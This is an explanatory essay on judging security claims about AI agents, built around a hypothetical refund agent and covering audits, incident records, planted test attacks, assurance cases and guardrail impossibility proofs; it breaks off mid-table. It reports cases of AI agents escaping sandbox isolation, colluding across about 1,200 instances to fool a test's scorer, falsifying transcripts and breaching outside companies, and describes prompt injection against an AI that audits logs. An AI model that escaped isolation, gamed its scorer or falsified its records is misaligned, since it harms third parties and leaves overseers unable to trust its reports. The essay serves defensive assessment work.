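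A company that presents an AIUC-1 certificate should provide the requirements its assessor applied and the evidence the assessor accepted for each. For a claim about refunds, the assessor also needs the agent's version, the number of attacks, the attempts allowed and the failures. Without these details, a certificate shows only that someone accepted the agent under the standard, not that at most 1 campaign in 200 succeeds.

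### Who pays the assessor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Some auditors also get work through the software companies whose tools collect the audit evidence. KPMG warns that such arrangements can threaten an auditor's independence through undue influence and self-interest.

In 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating audit evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). Delve denied this, saying that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. If the accusations are true, hundreds of companies may have reports that don't reflect how their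 controls work.

The AICPA has a related concern about auditors in general. In the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA vice president Carl Mayes says some firms rely too heavily on outside platforms without applying the professional judgement the standards require. Peer reviewers, accountants who check other firms' work, are now paying closer attention to firms that produce many SOC 2 reports.

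Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) advises companies to choose the auditor before the software platform and to check the auditor's licence, independence and peer-review status. Plante Moran has an interest in this advice because it sells audits, but the advice is easy to follow. In *Fortune*, Schellman CEO Avani Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman also sells AI assurance.

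A clean audit report is weak evidence if the auditor rarely finds fault, so a reader can ask how often it does. Suppose a control has a 50% chance of being sound before the audit. A clean report from a firm that passes 99% of sound controls and 95% of weak ones would raise that chance to only 51%. If the firm passes 90% of sound controls and 30% of weak ones, its clean report would raise the chance to 75%. Nobody knows these rates for real firms, but a firm that has never reported a failure should have to explain why.

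The refund company could reduce the conflict by having its board appoint the auditor and fix the fee before the work starts, and it should also limit the auditor's other jobs. FedRAMP lets assessors give advice unless that is likely to compromise their objectivity. For example, an assessor can point out that the suite has no Spanish emails and still judge the suite later, but an assessor who writes those emails would be judging their own work.

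### When an AI agent attests to a control

Companies can also have an AI agent collect the evidence and report that a control operated as intended. In the *TechRadar* article *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?*, Khushboo Kashyap (2026) treats the agent as something that itself needs checking.

An attesting agent is a kind of scorer, so its verdicts need the same comparison with human judgement, including on controls it passed. Unlike a simple script, an agent that reads the logs to audit the filter could also follow instructions it finds there. The refund company's logs contain emails from strangers, some of which include instructions meant for an AI. The auditor can test for this weakness by adding an obvious lapse and a harmless instruction to report no problems to a copy of the records, then checking whether the agent still reports the lapse.

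The attesting agent should have permission to read the evidence but not change it. Running it on a different model from the refund agent's is also safer, because two copies of one model may overlook the same things. A different model may still share some of those weaknesses, so this does not replace human checks.

The agent should link each conclusion to the original records. The auditor can then recheck a random sample of the conclusions before reading the agent's reasoning. If the agent reports that someone approved all 40 changes to the filter, an auditor can check all 40 in an afternoon. Mayes says that accountants must remain competent, objective and independent whatever tools they use, so an auditor who signs the report can't blame the agent for missing an unapproved change.

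## Reading incident records and production monitoring

An audit can establish that the refund agent's filter ran every day with the right settings. Incident records can show what real attackers tried when they wrote to the agent, whether any of them got money, who noticed and how long that took. Tests provide little evidence on these points, because testers choose the attacks and know when one is under way.

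Many companies will offer the assessor a quiet record, such as "no security incidents in the past 12 months". For the refund company, this could mean that:

- few people attacked the agent;
- people attacked it and the controls stopped them;
- some attacks succeeded and nobody noticed;
- somebody noticed but didn't report it, like a clerk who reverses a forbidden refund and files it as a customer's mistake.

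Only blocked attacks are evidence that the controls work, and a count of zero incidents doesn't include them.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests and found that its models had broken into real companies on three occasions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed, so Anthropic's count of such incidents would have been zero before the review. The review covered more than 141,000 transcripts, according to the newsletter The Deep View.

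### What a year without incidents proves

Suppose the refund company detected no successful attacks in a year. Let λ be the average number of successful attacks to expect in a year like that one, and let *d* be the share of them that monitoring notices. If successful attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of noticing none is e^(−*d*λ). As with a clean test run, the assessor finds the value at which this chance is 5%:

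> e^(−*d*λ) = 0.05
>
> λ = 3.0 / *d*

| Share of successful attacks that monitoring notices | 95% upper bound on successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| All | 3 |
| Half | 6 |
| One in four | 12 |
| One in ten | 30 |

Like the bound from a clean test run, this one applies to the long-run average, not to the number of successful attacks in a particular year. If monitoring detects one in four successful attacks, 10 could have occurred last year without any being detected, because the chance of missing all 10 is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%.

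The calculation also assumes that monitoring notices each successful attack independently of the others, which is doubtful. If one attacker finds a weakness and uses it 12 times, monitoring may miss all 12 for the same reason. The chance of that could be as high as 75%, whereas the formula implies 3%. The calculation further requires that the company knows *d* and that everyone who notices a successful attack reports it. The bound does not apply to next year if the filter, the agent or the attackers change.

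The assessor needs the number of campaigns to compare the bound with the company's claim. If attackers ran 2,400 campaigns in the year, 12 successes would be 0.5% of them, which is the limit of 1 in 200. If they ran only 24, almost half could have succeeded despite the same quiet record.

The claim covers only three months, in which the limit allows 3 successes at 200 campaigns a month. With no successes detected in that time, the upper bound on the actual number is 3 if monitoring detects every success, and 12 if it detects one in four. So a quarter with no detections would only just support the claim if monitoring were perfect, and would fall well short if it detected one in four.

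Searching old records can raise *d*, as Anthropic's review did, but the company has to choose what to search. Suppose the agent pays 90,000 refunds in the quarter, and reviewers read a random 600 and find none that the policy forbids. The upper bound on forbidden refunds is then 0.5%, or 450, which is far too high for checking a limit of 3. A program that compares every refund with the order's owner and the ceiling would find certain kinds of forbidden refund. Reviewers could then read the cases that need judgement, starting with customers who received several refunds.

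### The records to request

An assessor should ask for the underlying records as well as the number of incidents:

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | Every forbidden refund, every attempt that only the payment limit or a clerk stopped, and every alarm that staff investigated and closed |
| Exposure | Messages, refunds, other actions and users for each month, by route |
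| Discovery | Whether monitoring, an employee, a customer, the attacker or another outsider noticed first |
| Timing | When the attack began, when the first alarm came, when someone recognised it as an attack, and when the attacker lost access |
| Controls | Which controls failed, which held, and which were off or missing |
| Tests | Whether the suite had a similar case, and what the suite scored that day |

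The discovery records can give a rough estimate of *d*. Suppose the finance team checks a past year's payments without using the monitoring system and finds 8 forbidden refunds, of which monitoring had flagged 2. That suggests monitoring flags about 25% of forbidden refunds, although with only 8 cases the true share could be from 3% to 65%. The estimate is also wrong if the finance team tends to find the same obvious cases as the monitoring system.

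The average time to detection looks shorter than it is because it leaves out attacks that nobody ever found. Recent months also look safer than they were, because some incidents have not been discovered yet. If the company usually discovers a forbidden refund six weeks later, when it reconciles its accounts, its record for March is incomplete until the middle of May. The assessor should ask for the March record again then.

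For each incident, someone should replay the original attack on a copy of the system as it was at the time. If the nightly suite scored 100% on the day an attack succeeded, either the suite had no similar case or the attack used a route that the suite doesn't test.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to systematically log cases of agents misbehaving and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out those investigations or at least review them.

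### Planting harmless attacks in live traffic

A company can measure how much its monitoring detects by staging harmless attacks on its live system without telling the staff who watch for attacks. Planting failures in a copy of the system tests the nightly suite, but a staged attack on the live system also tests the alarms, the people who read them and the procedures they follow.

For the refund agent, it could work as follows:

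1. A senior manager approves the exercise. The head of finance and someone with the power to stop it know the details, but the alarm staff don't.
2. The tester sets up customer accounts that the company controls, with ordinary-looking orders, so that any money comes back.
3. On random dates, the tester sends attack emails by the normal route and records which ones the filter blocks.
4. On other dates, the company makes a few small forbidden refunds to those accounts. These show whether anyone notices an attack that has already succeeded.
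5. The tester records who noticed each refund, when, and what they did. After a fixed time, the tester reveals any that nobody noticed, reverses the payments and removes them from the company's incident figures.

The company should not loosen the live filter to let planted emails through, because real attackers would benefit too.

If staff notice 10 of 40 planted refunds, the estimate of *d* is 25%. With only 40 trials, the true share could be as low as 14%, which would raise the bound for a quiet year from 12 to 21. Real attackers may also be harder to notice than the testers, especially if staff learn to recognise the test accounts.

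OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it is adding tripwires and automated probes that regularly test whether controls work as intended. A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password, that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so it should raise few false alarms. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour by a model. Planting such behaviour would show how often it meets this target.

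### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in an environment designed to keep them off the internet, with some safeguards turned off so the results would reflect what the models could do. The agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

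OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to the test and decide they don't need to stop it. |
| 5 July | After another alarm, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service. They take it offline and make repairs. |
| 7 July | The security tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. |
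| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | An alarm about agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face. |

Both the isolation and the response to the early alarms failed. The leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not realise on 5 and 6 July that agents were coordinating with each other, although an internal team had seen some of that behaviour in May.

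Hugging Face made the attack public without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Detection took 11 days, measured from the agents' first access to the internet that month. But the first alarm came 11 days before that access, so a company that counted the first alarm as detection could claim to have detected the problem early. An assessor needs to know both when the alarm was raised and when someone understood it.

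A test of the agents' isolation could have given a perfect score during the incident. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out by another route. Earlier repairs had also seemed to work when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but an attempt about 35 hours later succeeded. A pass rate for either check would have been accurate for the route it tested, but adaptive testing of every service the agents could reach would have been more likely to find the weakness.

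OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says a reviewing model in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case it tested. These claims are plausible, but they come from tests on an incident OpenAI had already studied. They don't show how well the monitors would work on a different kind of attack or how many false alarms they would raise. An alarm would have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they didn't do effectively in June.

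The outside investigation can't settle which controls failed because, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, it did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The account of the failed controls therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's report, although OpenAI says it engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

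The investigators also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The falsified parts they saw were small, obvious tests, but an agent's record of its own actions still needs checking against an independent record, as the filter team's logs do.

Early accounts of an incident can also be incomplete. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's first post said its security team had discovered the unusual activity. Only the August report explained that the alarm behind this discovery came after Hugging Face's disclosure, and that staff had dealt with earlier alarms. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 28 July OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. The August report, however, describes how agents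 running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access to an internal service on 19 July. An assessor should therefore record the date of every incident report and ask for later versions.

### Binance's internal AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

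Five days later, Binance published an incident report that traces the attack to June, when an engineer's computer became infected (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. They later compromised a second engineer's computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. The theft followed nine days later.

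As at OpenAI, staff had responded to an early warning without ending the attack. Access limits then failed to keep the attackers from getting from one engineer's computer to the systems that authorise payments, and nobody stopped them between 20 and 29 October. Binance's co-CEO later said the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). Binance is now tightening those permissions and plans simulated attacks on its staff and three outside audits.

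The AI tool's role in the Binance theft is easy to exaggerate. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) points out that Binance's account is preliminary and does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself. Security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the tool was new and the other steps needed no AI.

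Before the theft, Binance reported intercepting 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026, and said its simulations had cut the phishing rate from 3.2% to 0.4%. Even 0.4% is 1 success in 250, and these attackers needed only two engineers' computers to reach the wallet developers. Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats during the year. If the October theft was the only one that got through, Binance stopped 57 out of 58, or 98%, but that percentage gives a $6.3 billion theft the same weight as any other threat.

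A filter for malicious instructions might not have helped. If the attackers used an employee's account to ask the AI tool for things the employee was allowed to do, their requests would have looked legitimate. A boundary test could have revealed more by checking whether the tool let one engineer's account reach another's systems. The refund company could similarly test what its agent would do for someone who has taken over a clerk's account, although the company's claim about outsiders doesn't cover that attack.

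### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents used flaws in other companies' business software that Anthropic had connected to its systems. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian report based on The Washington Post's coverage, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages.

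Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed limited information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said the intrusion did not expose its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with its model Claude. It also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a further dispute over whether the test was proper. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws, while Cathedral says it followed research standards.

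Cathedral, a security start-up, benefits if the intrusion looks dramatic, and Anthropic benefits if it looks minor, but their accounts are largely compatible. The controls on connected business software failed to keep Cathedral out, and Anthropic's monitoring worked at least in part. An assessor would need the timestamps to know how well the monitoring worked, because "some of the activity" could mean the first hour or the last, and "the same day" could mean the day of the first alarm or the day Cathedral sent its report.

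Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. This is another case of finding no incidents, and its value as evidence depends on how much of Cathedral's activity the monitoring missed.

A pass rate for Claude's guardrails would have been irrelevant to this intrusion, because Cathedral came in through other companies' software. Tests of each connected product's permissions might have found the weakness. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, called such connections a huge problem for everyone. The refund company should therefore include its suppliers' software when it lists the routes to its payment service and customer records.

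### Incident databases and reporting duties

Public databases collect incidents from many companies, and an operator may cite one to argue that attacks on systems like its own are rare. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that draws on news articles and uses AI to write summaries. Its entries vary greatly:

- OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the three break-ins that Anthropic found in its own tests, and classifies them as an incident because they caused actual harm.
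- OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) combines breaches at three cryptocurrency businesses in one entry.
- OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) describes a product launch that might lead to financial harm in future.
- OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) covers Binance's success in blocking fraud, five months before the theft.

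Adding up such entries would mix thefts with product launches. Even a list of confirmed attacks would need a consistent definition of one incident. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, writing about Anthropic's review, describes one action by a model that affected 15 systems. One database could record that as 1 incident and another as 15.

The larger problem is that an incident count has no denominator. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many agents were running, how many messages they received or how many people attacked them. If recorded incidents double in a year while the number of agents triples, incidents per agent fall by a third. The count can also rise because journalists pay more attention or companies get better at noticing attacks. A company with good monitoring may therefore appear in an incident database more often than a careless one.

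Laws that require companies to report incidents can make them less likely to withhold some, but a company can report only what it discovers. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into could not have reported intrusions they hadn't noticed, and one had still not heard from Anthropic when Anthropic published its findings, according to the security news site The Record. Lowenstein Sandler says late discovery affects whether an event counts as a breach and when a company has to notify others. Laws may define an incident differently, so the totals reported under them can't simply be added together.

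The assessor should ask the refund company's lawyers which reporting duties apply, then compare the internal incident log with everything the company has reported to regulators, insurers, banks and customers. If the company told its insurer about a stolen refund that doesn't appear in the log, the log is incomplete. If an incident in the log was never reported outside the company, there may be a good reason, such as a loss below the legal threshold, but someone should have recorded the reason at the time.

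Databases are more useful for finding attacks the company hasn't tested for. The assessor can read a year of entries about agents that handle money, pick out the incidents that could happen to the refund agent, and check whether the nightly suite, the red team's plan or the boundary tests cover each one.

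## Reaching a finding and deciding when it expires

The refund agent's assessor now has test scores, red-team reports, an audit and a list of incidents. Each kind of claim about the agent's controls needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The control is present | The assessor reads the live settings and traces emails by every route to the agent | A route that avoids the filter, or a version or setting that differs from the documented one |
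| It works on known attacks | Enough clean results from unrelated templates to bring the upper bound below the limit, judged by a scorer that people have checked | More missed attacks than the limit can plausibly explain |
| It resists adaptive attackers | Enough new campaigns to bring the upper bound below the limit, run under the stated threat model by testers who have beaten a weakened copy | For a limit of 1 in 200, two successes in 20 campaigns |
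| It worked throughout the period | The full change history, with records for every day or for days the assessor chose at random | One day with the filter off or wrongly set, if the claim allows no lapses |
| It limits damage when bypassed | Tests with the filter off, so that the payment service has to refuse forbidden refunds by itself | One refund above the ceiling or to the wrong customer |

If the true success rate were 1 in 200, two or more successes in 20 campaigns would happen only about once in 220 such exercises. A single success would happen in nearly 10% of them, so it casts doubt on the claim without refuting it.

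A claim can also lack support without being false. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested the parts of a simulated system under three levels of demand. In 17 of the 72 combinations, they had too little data for a fair comparison, so they recorded an abstention instead of a pass or fail. If the refund company's suite has no Spanish emails, the entry for Spanish should likewise read "not tested".

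### Writing an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system meets a stated requirement. It contains the claim, the reasoning and evidence for it, and the recorded doubts. Makers of medical devices and autonomous vehicles often have to show that their products are safe before selling them, and many use assurance cases to do so.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant that novices might use to cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold. It rests on smaller claims, including these:

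- The test requests represent what real misusers would ask for.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the live ones.
- The red team's members are more competent than the novices, and have enough resources and incentive to try hard.
- If the risk starts rising towards the threshold, the developer will correct it within a set time, such as a month.

A reader who doubts one of these can see which conclusions depend on it. For the refund agent, the argument would be that campaigns like those real attackers run rarely succeed against a copy of the system, and that the live system matched the copy all quarter. The first claim needs campaign results and a checked scorer, and the second needs the change history, so a red-team report alone supports only the first.

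Safety engineers call a recorded doubt a defeater, meaning anything that would weaken or invalidate a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers document defeaters inconsistently. It proposes a standard card for each defeater, which records who raised it, the system version, why it matters, any response, the remaining risk and what should prompt another look. The cards also keep rejected doubts, with the reasons for rejecting them. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two case studies, so there is little evidence yet that they improve assessments, but they take almost no effort to fill in.

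One card for the refund agent might record that clerks forward wrongly blocked emails straight to the agent. It would cite an April interview with a clerk as the source, note that nobody knows how many emails took this route, and tell the assessor to look again once the company closes the route.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters, or doubts, for a safety case about AI agents. One unresolved doubt, rated high, is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond. The paper explains that an open doubt shows where the case needs more evidence or argument, not that it will fail. That is reasonable, but the assessor should also say which open doubts would change the finding if they proved correct, because a neat diagram of claims can otherwise make weak evidence look strong.

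### Counting results that share a flaw

Suppose the assessor starts with even odds that the filter has a serious weakness, and a clean test result halves those odds. If three clean results are independent, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:8, a probability of 11%. If one AI scorer judged all three tests and cannot recognise the weakness, the second and third results may only repeat the first. The odds would then fall only to 1:2, or 33%.

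To see what lies between these cases, assume that a sound filter always gets a clean result and a weak one gets it half the time. Let *f* be the chance that the scorer is blind to the weakness, in which case every test looks clean. If the scorer is not blind, let a weak filter pass each test independently with probability *q*. Then:

> chance that a weak filter passes one test = *f* + (1 − *f*)*q* = 0.5
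>
> chance that it passes all three = *f* + (1 − *f*)*q*³

| Chance that the scorer is blind | Odds of a serious weakness after three clean results | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1:8 | 11% |
| 10% | 1:5.6 | 15% |
| 25% | 1:3.6 | 22% |
| 50% | 1:2 | 33% |

If someone later confirms that the scorer was blind, all three results no longer count as evidence and the odds return to 1:1. Having people label a sample of the results is therefore more useful here than running a fourth test with the same scorer.

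In real safety cases, two claims sometimes rest on the same proxy-evaluation method instead of independent evaluations. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists this as a defeater.

Researchers on safety-critical software have studied the problem for decades. Littlewood and Bloomfield (2004) presented *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* at a conference on nuclear installations. Littlewood and Wright later compared adding a second line of argument to adding a second safety system of a different design. In both cases, the benefit depends on how often the second fails together with the first.

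For each result, the assessor can record who or what scored it, who wrote the attacks, which copy of the system was tested and where the logs came from. Results that share one of these should count as a single result on any question where a fault in the shared part would matter, until someone has checked that part. The refund company's 90 nightly runs share all four. Reading the payment service's code and trying to obtain a refund above the ceiling share very little, so together they are much better evidence that the ceiling holds than either is alone.

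### When results disagree

Suppose the nightly suite has passed all 54,000 of its tests in a quarter, and then a tester gets the agent to refund another customer's order. The results do not conflict, because the suite never tests the payment service's ownership check. Many apparent conflicts disappear when the assessor compares the versions, routes, attackers and units counted. For those that remain, these rules help:

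- One reproduced failure refutes a claim that a fixed rule always holds, whatever the pass rate.
- If the claim allows some failures, the assessor counts each failure among tests of the same kind. One success in 20 red-team campaigns is 5%, and adding the nightly tests to the denominator would hide it.
- A different person should try to reproduce the failure on the same version, several times, because the agent's responses vary. If the attack works in 3 of 20 tries, it is still a serious failure.
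- A failure that nobody can reproduce stays in the finding if the payment record shows that it happened.
- When two logs disagree, the one that the filter team cannot edit carries more weight, and the period stays unresolved until someone explains the difference.
- When two scorers disagree, the assessor works out the finding with each. If the answer changes, the status is "unknown".

A good result on one claim should never make up for a bad result on another. For this reason, Zhu and Chang report each conclusion separately and give no combined pass or fail. A filter that catches 99% of attacks but blocks 10% of honest customers has failed the claim about honest customers, and averaging the two scores would hide that failure.

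### Pass marks and judgement

A fixed pass mark, such as 99% of attacks blocked, applies the same standard to every operator and is hard to negotiate down after a bad result. But operators can reach it by choosing easy tests. A filter that blocks 99.5% of obvious attacks would pass, while one that blocks 97% of well-disguised attacks would fail, even if the second filter protects customers better. A pass mark also doesn't account for the consequences of a failure. An assessor using reasoned judgement can consider both the difficulty of the tests and those consequences, but two assessors may reach different answers, and one who wants repeat business can usually find reasons to approve.

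Zhu and Chang show how to use a threshold carefully. Before their test, they decided to tolerate a false detection rate of up to 20%. They observed no false detections in 20 components, but compared the limit with the upper bound on the rate, 13.9%, rather than with the observed zero. They then labeled the result "safety confirmed", which would mislead anyone who did not know the limit was 20%. An operator that publishes such a label should print the limit beside it.

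The refund company's claim already sets the numerical limits, which leaves the assessor to judge whether the evidence is relevant to them. FedRAMP took a similar approach in the pilot of its 20x route, requiring assessors to combine measurement with expert judgement and to document where they used each. It also barred them from giving an overall recommendation on whether a service met the requirements, because FedRAMP itself would decide.

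FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot. The new assessment rules omit the ban, but according to FedRAMP's guide to the changes, assessors no longer make overall recommendations where FedRAMP grants the certification itself. Agencies that sponsor a service under the older process usually still rely on assessors for complete recommendations.

Separating the finding from the decision suits the refund company too, because the assessor knows how strong the evidence is and the head of finance knows how much the company can afford to lose. But without an overall conclusion, a manager can quote the favourable parts and ignore the rest. The assessor can make this harder by putting everything on one page and giving each claim a plain status. FedRAMP similarly asks for a summary of what worked, what failed, what lacked support and what remained in dispute.

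### What the guardrail proof establishes

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Operators might cite it to excuse a failure, and critics to dismiss guardrails altogether.

The proof appears in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026). It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The argument goes as follows:

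1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer.
2. Take a large number *n* and the statement "every program that prints prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found that prompt, and print it.
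4. The program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount for everything else. For large *n*, it is shorter than *n* bits, so the statement is false. This is a contradiction, and no such proof can exist.

The argument shows that a checker cannot prove some true statements about forbidden prompts. But those statements concern the length of the programs that print a prompt, and a filter can recognise an attack without computing that length. Vassilev moves from the unprovable statements to prompts that "will evade any policy" without showing that such prompts follow from them. The paper even defines the prompts in the proof as ones that the policy blocks.

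A filter that blocks every message is also a counterexample to the broad conclusion, because it is finite and no attack gets past it. Such a filter is useless, so any theorem about guardrails has to require that they let harmless messages through.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) include that requirement in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They assume a model that can produce any finite text. A guard can then block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine correctly whether an output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on computer programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not. Any guard that enforces the second ban by reading the programs will be wrong about infinitely many of them.

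A guard can be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still rarely make a mistake. For any fixed mix of outputs, some finite set accounts for more than 99.9% of traffic. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else lets no forbidden output through and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of traffic. Amer and colleagues use this argument to show that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate, but the argument doesn't show how to build such a guard. They also point out that when outputs have a maximum length, as real ones do, a perfect guard exists in principle.

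Nor do the proofs say how easily an attacker can find a failure. Amer and colleagues treat that as a separate quantity:

> expected loss per use ≥ chance that the user is an attacker × chance that the attacker succeeds × loss from a success

The refund company faces 200 campaigns a month and loses $50 on each one that succeeds. It loses $50 a month if 1 campaign in 200 succeeds and $5,000 if half do. The proof that some email can get past the filter holds in both cases, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the assessor's view of this filter.

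*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) identifies a different kind of limit in filters' computing power. It shows that filtering prompts cannot make certain models safe, but acknowledges that the model it constructs may behave in contrived ways.

Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it sees every action and can stop each one. The refund ceiling can be enforced this way, provided that every payment goes through the service that enforces it. A monitor can't perfectly enforce a ban on refunds to customers who lie about a broken parcel, because the payment request looks the same whether or not the customer is lying.

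NIST draws three practical lessons: keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. These are sensible, though red-team results already supported them without a proof. Vassilev aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, which an assessor can test. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues represent each red-teamer's result as a curve relating hours spent to harmful requests fulfilled.

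If testers need 40 hours to find an email that wins a $50 refund, an attacker has little reason to try. But if the same email works 500 times, it is worth $25,000, so the company should also measure how quickly it detects and blocks repeats.

### What makes a finding expire

A finding that someone loosened the filter in February stays true, but it expires as a guide to how the system currently works. The assessor should list the events that would make it expire, the parts of the finding each event affects and the work needed to renew those parts.

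| Event | What lapses | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or changed prompt in the agent | Results for the whole agent, and the scorer's error rates | End-to-end tests, new campaigns and a labelled sample |
| New filter version or threshold | Detection and false alarm rates | Unseen attacks, harmless emails and new campaigns |
| New tool or permission | The list of routes and the limits on damage | Boundary tests by every route |
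| New data source, file type or language | Any rate that assumed the old mix of traffic | Tests with the new material |
| New kind of attack | The claim about adaptive attackers | Campaigns by testers who know about it |
| Incident or near miss | Every statement that relied on the control that failed | A replay of the attack, and an audit of that control |

The finding also needs an expiry date, because attackers can improve without the company noticing. If a vendor hosts the model or the filter, the contract should require notice of changes, since the nightly suite will detect only some of them.

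An event can invalidate some findings and leave others valid. A new model does not change the payment ceiling, for example, and an alarm about unusual traffic does not prove that a control has failed. In Zhu and Chang's simulation, a detector set up with data from one level of demand raised alarms in 29 of 45 checks, although nothing was broken. All 29 came from the 30 checks at the other two levels of demand, and they correctly showed that the old baseline no longer applied. If the share of Spanish emails doubles, the refund company should measure the filter's error rates again before concluding that the filter has got worse.

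Frequent updates are harder to handle. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its model and filters every 24 hours, so a finding about one version would last a day. The safety case therefore relies partly on procedure, with the red team continuing to work after release and the developer forecasting risk a month ahead, allowing for the possibility that the safeguards suddenly stop working. If the refund company moves to daily updates, its assessor could examine how the company tests and approves each one, and run new campaigns regularly to check that this process keeps the filter effective.

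### A finding on the refund agent

After the finance team has reconciled the accounts for March, the assessor might issue this page:

> **Finding of 21 May 2027: email filter 3.2 and refund agent 41, 1 January to 31 March 2027**
>
> The evidence does not show that at most 1 campaign in 200 ended with a forbidden refund. It contradicts the company's claim about harmless emails. The payment service's fixed limits worked in every test.

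| Statement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
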